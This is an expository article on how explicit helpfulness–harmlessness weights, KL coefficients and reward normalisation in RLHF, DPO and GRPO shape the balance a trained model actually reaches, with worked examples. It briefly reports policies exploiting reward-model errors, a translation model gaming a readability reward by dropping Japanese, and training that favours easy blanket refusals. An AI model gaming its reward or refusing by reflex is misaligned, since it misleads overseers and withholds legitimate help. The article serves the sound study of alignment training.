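# Explicit trade-off weights in alignment training: what the numbers do and whether they deliver the intended balance

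## Where do trade-off numbers enter the training of a language model?

Developers who turn a language model into an assistant usually want it to answer the questions it gets without helping anyone do serious harm. Some requests put these goals in conflict, and developers often settle the conflict by writing a number into the training procedure, such as a weight of 0.5 on one score or a ceiling on another. Several stages of training lie between that number and the finished model's behaviour, and each stage can change the number's effect.

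### From comparisons to a trained model

Trade-off numbers are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and related methods, which train a model on people's judgements of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model that can respond to questions. They then collect comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now only one part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after its initial training on web text, but it is still easiest to see where a trade-off can enter by looking at these three steps.

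The classic case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its model GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The fine-tuned GPT-3 served as the reference model. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt; nine answers yield 36 pairwise comparisons. A reward model trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts learned to give any answer a single score. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

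The step from comparisons to scores rests on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

P(a labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the labeller's choice. The formula uses only the gap between scores, as Lambert points out, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, so they shifted the scores to make the contractors' own demonstrations average zero. A single score has no meaning by itself, but the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller would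 choose the higher-scoring answer over the other.

A reward model only approximates its labellers' judgments, and a policy trained solely to maximise its score will end up exploiting its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the reference model, which is the model it started from. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Suppose the reference model refuses a certain request 20% of the time and the policy refuses it 80% of the time, with the wording of both kinds of answer unchanged. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8), or about 0.83. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.083 points of reward, so training favours the change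 only if the extra refusals raise the average reward by more than that. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

### What a single score hides

There is no trade-off so far because there is only one score. In the following example, a user asks which household chemicals give off poisonous gas when mixed, and three possible answers each have invented scores for two qualities.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
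|---|---|---|
| Full: the mixtures, the quantities and the gases | 3 | −3 |
| Partial: which products to keep apart, no quantities | 2 | 1 |
| Refusal | −2 | 2 |

A labeller who judges helpfulness ranks a full answer first, a partial answer second and a refusal last. A labeller who judges harmlessness ranks them in reverse. A single reward model is then fitted to their pooled comparisons. If each labeller supplies half the data, every pair splits evenly and all three responses get the same score. If 60% of the data concerns helpfulness, the full answer wins 60% of its comparisons, the partial answer 50% and the refusal 40%, so the full answer gets the highest score. If 40% of the data concerns helpfulness, the refusal gets the highest score. No split of the data puts the partial answer above both of the others, although many people would choose it.

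*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the general result that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled judgements ranks alternatives by their Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often, on average, voters prefer them to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores, so real reward models follow this ranking only approximately.

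Real reward models can also do better than the example suggests, because they take the prompt as input and can learn which quality matters for it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness to train an early Anthropic assistant. Reward models trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, which is strong evidence that the two goals conflict. Models trained on a mixture still did reasonably well on both. Bai and colleagues suggest that such a model may in effect classify the request first and then score the answer accordingly.

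The balance in a pooled reward model depends on the number of comparisons of each kind and on the instructions given to labellers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness when they collected training data, but asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. These instructions made a large trade-off without expressing it as a coefficient.

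When helpfulness and harmlessness are scored separately, someone has to choose explicitly how to combine the scores. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In their example, a user asks for advice on becoming a serial killer, and a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness while a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. In the table above, if helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, the partial answer has the highest total for every w between 0.2 and 0.8.

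### Four places for a number

With several scores the training objective becomes

J(π) = E[w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₖrₖ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, x is a prompt from the training set, y is the policy's answer, and E is the average over prompts and answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) bases its survey of the field on this objective, with a single reward in place of the sum. Combining several scores into one weighted sum is called linear scalarisation. Doubling every weight has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so the weights and β are not independent.

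A trade-off number enters training most directly as a weight wᵢ in the sum of scores. A developer can also limit one score rather than add it to the sum, as in Safe RLHF, which trains the policy to maximise helpfulness while keeping its average score from a harmfulness model below a set threshold. A number can also be part of a reward, as the points a response gains or loses under a written rule. For example, a second model acting as grader might give one point to a refusal that avoids lecturing the user. Finally, the developer can choose the number after training. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) trains one model for each reward and then averages the models' parameters, using a mixing coefficient chosen at that stage.

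### Stated weight and delivered balance

In all four places, the nominal weight is the number the developer states. The effective weight is that number's influence on the training updates, which depends on the scale and spread of the scores and on the algorithm used. The realised balance is how the finished model trades one goal against another, measured on its responses. The nominal weight is easily mistaken for the realised balance, but the two can differ for ordinary reasons.

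The effect of a weight depends partly on the scale of the scores it multiplies. Suppose labellers agree 95% of the time about which of two answers is less harmful, but only 60% of the time about which is more helpful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 95% agreement corresponds to a gap of about 2.9 points between the answers' scores, and 60% to a gap of about 0.4. If both scores are weighted 0.5, the harmlessness gap changes the weighted sum about seven times as much as the helpfulness gap.

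Some goals are also easier to learn than others. Bai and colleagues found that on prompts written to provoke harmful answers, a policy can probably score very well by just saying "I can't answer that", which takes little skill. In one of their earlier training runs, the harmlessness score rose to the upper end of the range in the comparison data while helpfulness looked under-trained, so they expected the assistant to be very hard to misuse but not very helpful. They partly fixed this by using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts, which changed the balance through the data rather than the reward. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) similarly concludes, from experiments with several algorithms and model families, that different objectives need different amounts of learning effort and that fixed weights don't account for this.

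The same change in a weight can have very different effects in different models. Bai and colleagues also tried a weight λ one step earlier, on the harmlessness term of the loss used to fit the reward model. Raising λ from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. These figures describe reward models and don't directly measure the assistants trained against them, but the small effect of a tenfold change on the larger model is a reason not to take the number at face value.

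### The Pareto front

Measuring the balance a model actually reaches takes some care, because the model can also change in ways unrelated to balance. The next example uses five trained models, again with invented scores.

| Model | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 3 |
| Q | 7 | 7 |
| R | 6 | 6 |
| S | 4 | 8 |
| T | 3 | 9 |

Q beats R on both qualities, so nobody who cares only about these two would pick R. The other four, including Q, form the Pareto front, where any gain on one quality means a loss on the other. Moving from Q to P changes the balance between the qualities, while moving from R to Q improves both. Reporting the move from R to Q as a success for a new weight confuses an improvement with a change of balance.

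If a weighted sum chooses among the five models, any weight on helpfulness between one third and two thirds selects Q. Raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore changes nothing, but a small increase past two thirds switches the choice to P. No weight selects S, even though S is on the front, because S beats Q only when the weight on helpfulness is below 0.25 and beats T only when it is above 0.5. Training searches far more than five possible models, which makes these jumps smaller but doesn't guarantee that they disappear.

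Outside toy examples, nobody knows where the Pareto front lies. Rame and colleagues note that better data, another algorithm or a different starting model could all push it outward, so they define it relative to one training procedure and compare methods only within that procedure. *Dynamic Reward Weighting* shows that the front depends on the model. Under identical settings, shortening the answers of two small open models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, consistently made the answers less accurate, and the paper's method brought limited gains on these models.

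### What it takes for the knob to work

A developer who calls a trade-off number a working knob is claiming that changing the number shifts the actual balance in the stated direction and by a predictable amount, including on prompts unlike those used in training.

The direction of a weight's effect is the easiest thing to show. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), a model trained only on a harmlessness reward had the highest harmlessness score in the comparison, but its helpfulness score fell markedly. This establishes the direction at the extreme, where helpfulness has no weight. It doesn't show what happens at intermediate weights such as 0.4 or 0.6, which developers would want to use.

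Results at two end points are not enough to predict the results at the weights between them. Rame and colleagues see a critical problem with weighted sums: small changes in preference may produce large changes in the solution. A developer using weighted sums has to train many models on a fine grid of weights to cover the possible trade-offs. Rame and colleagues argue for mixing models after training largely because of that expense.

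Results on new prompts depend heavily on the choice of scorer. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* evaluated its models with the same reward and cost models used to train them, for consistency. Such a test can show that a policy has learned to produce responses those models score well, even where the scores are wrong. To measure how misleading this can be, Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and compared the scores it received from both. The two agreed fairly well up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores.

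Ouyang and colleagues had people judge answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They also tried prompts that customers had written for the older GPT-3 models, and the results changed little. The labellers compared answers by overall preference, at a single setting of the training recipe. To test a trade-off weight, people would need to judge answers to unfamiliar prompts at several settings of the weight, scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

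## What does a weight on a reward do, mathematically?

Such a test is easier to interpret if its result can be compared with a prediction. The training objective has an exact solution, so we can work out the balance a weight would produce if training succeeded completely, then check how far real training falls short.

### The best policy in closed form

Take a single prompt and write R(y) for the weighted sum of an answer's scores, w₁r₁(y) + … + wₖrₖ(y). The objective for that prompt is

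J = Σ π(y) · [R(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Since R(y) is the same number as β ln e^(R(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J = −β Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β))]

This is almost −β times a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the products π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β) don't add up to one, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z, makes them so, and adds a constant β ln Z that no choice of policy can affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

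π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Ideal training starts from the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's weighted score. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) gives this formula for a single reward and credits it to earlier work. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses it with a weighted sum of rewards, as here.

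Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. It cancels, though, in the odds between two answers to the same prompt:

ln[π*(A) / π*(B)] = ln[π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] + (w₁/β)(r₁(A) − r₁(B)) + … + (wₖ/β)(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))

The weights in this line set an exchange rate between score units. With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, an extra point of safety makes up for losing two thirds of a point of helpfulness. Every weight is also divided by β, so doubling the weights has the same effect as halving β. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) make the same observation in *IncentRL* about a different KL penalty, which applies to the outcomes of actions, and conclude that β = 1 has no universal meaning as a balanced setting.

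If the scores come from Bradley–Terry reward models, the gap between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the labellers' odds of preferring one to the other. The ideal policy's odds of choosing A over B are then the reference model's odds multiplied by the helpfulness labellers' odds to the power w₁/β and the safety labellers' odds to the power w₂/β. With a single reward of weight 1, β at 1 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the policy would choose A as often as labellers do. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the labellers' odds to the tenth power, so a mild preference of 2 to 1 becomes 1,024 to 1.

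### Two answers, two scores

Suppose a user asks for something risky and the model has only two possible replies. Reply A complies and scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for safety. Reply B refuses and scores −1 for helpfulness and 2 for safety. The reference model gives each reply half the time.

With weights of 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety, both replies total 0.5 and the policy stays at even odds. With 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, A totals 1.0 and B totals 0.2. At β = 1, this gap of 0.8 gives odds of e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1, in favour of A. At β = 0.1, the odds are e^8, or about 2,980 to 1. The table shows how often the ideal policy complies at other settings.

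| Weight on helpfulness | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 31% | 17% | 0.03% |
| 0.45 | 40% | 31% | 1.8% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 60% | 69% | 98.2% |
| 0.60 | 69% | 83% | 99.97% |

A weight of 0.6 therefore produces a mild leaning in one column and a near-certainty in another. At β = 1, the policy goes from complying 10% of the time to complying 90% of the time as the weight rises from about 0.23 to 0.77. At β = 0.1, the same change happens between about 0.47 and 0.53, and changing the weight outside that range has almost no effect. A developer who tries only 0.3 and 0.7 at β = 0.1 would see a policy that almost never complies at the first weight and almost always complies at the second.

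The reference model also affects the result, especially at high β. If it refuses this request nine times in ten, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give a compliance rate of only 20% at β = 1, but 99.7% at β = 0.1. The same weights applied to two starting models can therefore produce different behaviour, even when the reward models are identical and training is perfect.

Raising the weight on helpfulness, with β and the safety weight held fixed, can't lower average helpfulness. Differentiating the formula shows that the average helpfulness score changes at a rate equal to the variance of that score across the policy's answers, divided by β, and a variance can't be negative. When a policy gives the same reply 99.97% of the time, that variance is close to zero, so raising the weight has almost no effect. Developers often make their weights add up to one, however, so raising one weight lowers the other.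 In that case, raising the helpfulness weight guarantees only that average helpfulness minus average safety won't fall. If the more helpful answers to a prompt also score much higher on safety, cutting the safety weight weakens the overall push away from the reference model, and helpfulness can drop along with safety.

### Points have no common unit

The example so far assumes that a point of helpfulness and a point of safety are comparable. Suppose someone retrains the safety model and its scores double, to −4 for A and 4 for B, with every ranking unchanged. Under the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A now totals 0.2 and B totals 1.0. At β = 1, B is now 2.2 times as likely as A, the reverse of the earlier result. Halving the safety weight to 0.2 restores the old policy. If the developer then rescales the weights to add up to one, giving 0.75 and 0.25, β must also rise from 1 to 1.25 to keep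 that policy.

Reward models can easily differ in scale like this, because the size of a Bradley–Terry gap depends on how careful the labellers are. Suppose careful labellers would pick the safer of two answers 95% of the time, which gives a gap of 2.9 points. If they instead choose at random in one judgement out of five, they pick the safer answer 86% of the time, and the fitted gap shrinks to 1.8. The answers haven't changed, but at the same weight, safety now has almost 40% less influence on the policy.

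Fitting a reward model also makes the size of its score gaps partly arbitrary. When every labeller agrees about a pair, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the two scores widens, so no finite gap is best. The gap the model learns depends on how long it was trained and on any penalty for large scores. Two reward models that agree on every ranking can therefore have quite different spreads of scores.

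Even with perfectly consistent labellers and perfect fitting, the scores would measure how much labellers agree, not how much the difference matters. If 99% of labellers say that a curt reply is worse than a polite one, the gap between the two scores is 4.6 points. If labellers split 80 to 20 over which of two hacking tutorials is more dangerous, the gap is 1.4. In a weighted sum built from these scores, the difference in tone counts more than three times as much as the difference in danger, which is probably not what a safety weight was meant to achieve.

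The arbitrary zero point matters less. Zhou and colleagues restate a result from the original work on direct preference optimisation that adding the same amount to all the scores for a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if the amount differs from prompt to prompt. The zero point starts to matter when a developer uses the scores for something other than comparing answers. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a small network to predict suitable weights for each prompt, and describe the weights as reflecting the relative importance of each objective. The network learns from preferred responses. Each reward model scores the response, and a softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If two reward models both give a response 1 point, each gets a weight of 0.5. If someone adds 2 to everything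 the first model outputs, its weight becomes 0.88 (with the softmax's temperature at 1), although it ranks every pair of answers exactly as before. Unless the developer first makes the scores comparable across reward models, weights derived this way depend partly on each model's arbitrary zero point.

Decision analysts faced the same problem decades ago. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the usual reference for the point that a weight means nothing without the range of the scale it multiplies. Whether cost matters more than safety in choosing a car, for example, depends on whether the prices differ by 50 dollars or by 50,000. The standard remedy is swing weighting. The decision-maker imagines an option that is worst on everything, judges how valuable it would be to swing each quality from its worst level to its best, and sets the weights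 in proportion. Dividing each swing weight by the range of its scale gives the coefficient per point. In the example, suppose the developer judges the swings in helpfulness and safety to be worth 0.6 and 0.4. Helpfulness runs over 4 points and the rescaled safety score over 8, so the coefficients are 0.15 and 0.05. Their ratio is 3 to 1, the same as that of the weights that restored the old policy, 0.75 and 0.25.

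Swing weighting is harder for language models than for cars because the range of scores changes from prompt to prompt. Among possible replies to a request for a soup recipe, safety scores might differ by a tenth of a point, and a safety weight of 0.4 would have almost no effect. Among replies to a request about explosives, they might differ by ten points. Rescaling the scores separately for each prompt, so that every quality runs from 0 to 1, creates a different problem. *Utility Theory Violations by Multi-Criteria Hierarchical Weighting Methods* (Lund, 1994) proved by counterexample that some common weighting methods violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option nobody would choose shouldn't change the choice among the rest. Rescaling by range can violate it too. With only A and B available, the rescaled scores for helpfulness and safety are (1,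 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 favour A. Now add a third reply of random letters, scoring −9 for helpfulness and 2 for safety. The helpfulness range triples, B's rescaled helpfulness rises from 0 to 0.67, and B wins by 0.8 to 0.6. The unscaled formula doesn't have this defect, since the odds between A and B depend only on A and B. This matters in practice because some training algorithms normalise scores within each batch or group of answers.

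Some researchers respond by dropping weights. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from the view that helpfulness and harmlessness have "no natural scalarization". Its method maximises one objective, sets lower bounds on the others and works from pairwise comparisons without scoring individual answers. A developer still has to decide how much safety is enough, but does so by choosing those bounds instead of weights.

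### Can a weighted sum reach every trade-off?

*Dynamic Reward Weighting* also claims that a fixed weighted sum "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". If that held for language models, some good compromises would be out of reach whatever weights a developer chose. The general concern is an old one in engineering design, and its classic source is *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997).

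If we plot each available model by its helpfulness and harmlessness, all the points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. Maximising the total means moving that line outward until it touches the last available point. A point in a dent in the front, such as model S (4 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness) in the earlier table of five models, is never that last point, whatever the weights.

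But suppose a developer can also randomise, answering with model Q (7 and 7) a quarter of the time and model T (3 and 9) otherwise. This mixture averages 4 for helpfulness and 8.5 for harmlessness, which beats S. If mixtures count as available models, S is no longer on the Pareto front, and the front no longer has a dent.

Language models can do this mixing internally because a policy is a probability distribution over answers. Averaging two policies gives another policy, whose expected scores are the averages of the original two policies' expected scores. The expected scores of all possible policies therefore form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it.

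Proving this takes more work when a policy makes a series of decisions. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set of achievable scores is convex for policies that may randomise, in problems with finitely many states and actions. They note that researchers had believed otherwise for more than a decade, and that this belief was the main reason for thinking weighted sums inadequate. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, showed that for tasks of fixed length the set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and that strictly positive weights find all the Pareto-optimal randomised policies and no others. For deterministic policies, which always do the same thing in the same situation, they confirmed the old objection that weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal ones.

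*Dynamic Reward Weighting* cites *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), among other works, to support its claim. The survey treats stochastic policies separately from deterministic ones, and Lu and colleagues name it as one of the sources of the belief they refute. The claim is therefore wrong as a statement about every policy a language model could in principle follow.

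*Dynamic Reward Weighting* might still be right about the policies that a given network can reach in a given training run. It also argues that the mapping from a network's parameters to its scores is highly non-linear and non-convex. This is surely true, but such a mapping doesn't always produce a dent in the front. Suppose a network with one parameter θ complies with probability 1 / (1 + e^−θ). The mapping from θ to the average scores is curved, but as θ varies the averages cover the whole straight line between A and B. A dent appears only if some mixtures are missing, for example if a small network can learn to behave like Q or like T but can't learn both behaviours and alternate between them. Training can also settle on a poor solution that no small change improves. On one problem in *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that take the weights as an input, the agent collapsed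 to such local solutions and missed part of the front. On the benchmark's problems with non-convex fronts, weighted sums performed less well than a smoothed alternative.

*Dynamic Reward Weighting* reports experiments on training runs of this kind. One of its methods raises the reward whenever a checkpoint extends the front. With one algorithm and weights that favoured accuracy, this method increased average accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 83.2% to 85.0% and cut the average answer from 701 tokens to 619. The fixed-weight baselines covered only three weightings. The results show that those three runs could be improved on, but they don't rule out that other fixed weights could have done as well.

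Deployment can bring the dents back for reasons that have little to do with training. Many applications use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so makes the policy deterministic. If A and B start with different words, a policy that complies 52% of the time under random sampling complies every time under greedy decoding. The mixtures that the weights selected are lost, and the convexity argument no longer applies because it depends on them.

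### Jumps along a straight front

Even if every point on the front can be reached, it may not be possible to choose a particular one. The Pareto front of a convex polytope is made of flat pieces whose corners are deterministic policies. With two objectives, an optimal policy needs to mix at most two of these policies, according to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026). *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) similarly describes the front as policies at neighbouring corners, joined by edges.

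Answers A and B form such an edge. Without a KL penalty, any weight on helpfulness above 0.5 makes the best policy always comply, and any weight below 0.5 makes it always refuse. At exactly 0.5 every mixture is equally good, so the weight doesn't determine which one training should produce. Lu and colleagues point out that almost all weights lead to corners. The rare weights that allow a mixture are useless in practice, since a tiny error in the weight moves the policy to a corner. Wu and colleagues give a similar one-step case in which raising a penalty's coefficient from 0.72 to 0.73 drops the task reward from one to zero.

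Lu and colleagues fix the problem by adding a strongly concave term to the reward, which curves downward everywhere and so rounds off the flat pieces. On simulated robot-control tasks, their algorithm gave more consistent results across random seeds than other weighted-sum methods did. The KL penalty in RLHF is already a term of this kind, which is why the table above shows a gradual change at β = 1 and nearly a jump at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the change from 10% to 90% compliance would occur between weights of 0.497 and 0.503. A developer who lowers β so that training optimizes reward more strongly also makes the model's behavior more sensitive to small changes in the trade-off weight, perhaps without meaning to. This sensitivity is one thing to look for in an experiment that tries several fixed weights, such as the seven that Dai and colleagues compared with Safe RLHF.

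Qiu and colleagues replace the weighted sum with Tchebycheff scalarisation, which finds the best achievable score for each objective, multiplies each shortfall from that score by a weight, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. For A and B with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and no KL penalty, the solution is to comply exactly 60% of the time, and that percentage changes smoothly with the weights. The units still matter, because doubling the safety scores while keeping the same weights lowers the compliance rate to 43%.

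### Weights without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning, and weights can enter there too. The method runs the closed-form solution backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the next step, in which Rafailov and colleagues replace π* with the model being trained and insert this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. Z cancels because both answers in a comparison share a prompt, and the language model then serves as its own reward model.

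Zhou and colleagues extended this to several objectives in a method called MODPO. Write L(y) for ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), h for helpfulness and s for safety. Setting w_h·h + w_s·s equal to the right-hand side of the formula above and solving for the helpfulness gap gives

h(A) − h(B) = (β/w_h)(L(A) − L(B)) − (w_s/w_h)(s(A) − s(B))

Training fits the right-hand side to helpfulness comparisons, while a safety model trained beforehand supplies the last term, the margin. In the running example, the helpfulness gap is 4 and the safety gap is −4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the margin term adds 2.67, which leaves 1.33 for (β/0.6)(L(A) − L(B)). L(A) − L(B) is therefore 0.8/β, which matches the closed form. Doubling the safety scores changes this difference to −0.8/β, so this method has the same units problem.

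A simpler approach is to train on both sets of comparisons at once and put the weights on the two DPO losses. This has a different solution from weighting the rewards, although the two methods look the same. For A and B, helpfulness labellers prefer A 98.2% of the time and safety labellers 1.8% of the time. Loss weights of 0.6 and 0.4 make the model fit the weighted average of these rates, 59.6%. At β = 0.1, that produces odds of about 50 to 1 for complying, while the same weights on the rewards produce 2,980 to 1. Readers can therefore learn very little from a published weight of 0.6 without knowing what it multiplies.

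Zhou and colleagues compared these methods on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained models at six weights from 0 to 1, with β at 0.1 and at 0.5. In the main comparison, they used two existing reward models both to label the training data and to score the results. MODPO's fronts were at least as good as those from reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, and consistently better than those from loss weighting. Training one model took about 4 GPU-hours with MODPO and about 14 with reinforcement learning.

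In theory, MODPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum at every weight. In these experiments, MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, while reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that refusing is such an easy way to be harmless that reinforcement learning finds it without much exploration. If so, the training method affected the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness even though the weights, β and the theoretical optimum were the same. The plots are less informative about how reliably a given weight produces a given balance, because Zhou and colleagues tested each model repeatedly during training and left out the results that weren't on a front.

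## Does a weight keep its meaning while training runs?

The closed-form solution uses the weighted scores as they are, but many training algorithms rescale them first, by a factor that can change at every step. A fixed weight can therefore gain or lose influence during a run.

### How GRPO rescales a reward

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a widely used algorithm of this kind. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, often between 4 and 16. Each response j gets a total score Rⱼ, the weighted sum of its rewards. Its advantage is

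Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − m) / s

where m and s are the mean and the standard deviation of the totals in the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Older algorithms train a second network to predict how well a response should score. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which is cheaper.

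Dividing by s puts every prompt on the same footing, whether its responses differ by a hundredth of a point or by ten points. It also discards the size of the difference. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, illustrate this with groups of two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. The advantages are −1 and +1 in either case, so a response gets no extra credit for meeting the second goal. (The paper prints ±0.71 because it uses n − 1 rather than n in the standard deviation.)

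A weight can lose its effect in the same way. In the earlier example, a risky request has two possible replies, A, which complies, and B, which refuses. A's total exceeds B's by 0.08 when the weight on helpfulness is 0.51, and by 3.92 when it is 0.99. Dividing by s turns both gaps into the same advantages, so the two weights produce the same training. GRPO applies the KL penalty separately, after this division. With groups of 16 and β at 1, the push towards A balances the penalty when the policy complies about 97% of the time, at either weight. The closed-form solution gave 52% for the weight of 0.51 and 98% for 0.99.

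Real prompts have many possible responses, so changing the weights alters both the order of those responses and their relative distances. But doubling every weight no longer acts like halving β, and under GRPO it has no effect because the factor of two cancels.

### The most variable reward dominates

Within a group, every reward is divided by the same s, so the division doesn't change the balance between them. That balance depends on how much each weighted reward varies from response to response. Suppose two independent rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 10 and 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05. The advantage then has a correlation of 10/10.05, or 0.995, with the first reward and 1/10.05, or 0.10, with the second. Training would barely respond to the second reward, although the developer weighted the two equally. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara,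 Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves the general formula for these correlations in very large groups.

Their formula gives a worse result when goals conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness often do. If the correlation between the two rewards is −0.5, the second reward's correlation with the advantage is −0.42. Training then tends to push the second reward down, despite its positive weight.

A reward with a large spread does not necessarily matter more or carry more information. Ichihara and colleagues simulated a choice among 50 options with three rewards that reflected nearly the same underlying value but had random noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all.

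Their remedy, MO-GRPO, computes a separate advantage for each reward and adds the results:

Aⱼ = w₁(r₁ⱼ − m₁)/s₁ + … + wₖ(rₖⱼ − mₖ)/sₖ

In MO-GRPO, all the weights are 1. In the example above, each reward has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage if the two rewards are independent, and 0.5 if they conflict. Doubling a reward model's scores no longer changes the advantage, which removes the units problem.

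Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A small Llama model trained with GRPO raised its Japanese readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually by not writing Japanese at all. GPT-4o-mini judged the translations against those of the untrained model.

| Llama-3.2-3B, English to Japanese | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate |
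|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

In translation to Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. The figure was 70.7% with Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by s. This fits the explanation that adding the raw rewards together causes the imbalance.

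There are other ways to fix the problem besides normalising every group. When Ichihara and colleagues added a heavy penalty for output in the wrong language, GRPO's rate of such output dropped to 1.2%. Its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to the 74.0% of MO-GRPO with the same penalty. In the Japanese task, they also tried scaling each reward by a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated beforehand from older translation data. This worked almost as well as MO-GRPO, and they conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than per-group normalisation. A fixed scale also keeps the exchange rate between the goals constant throughout training, but estimates from one dataset can be wrong for another.

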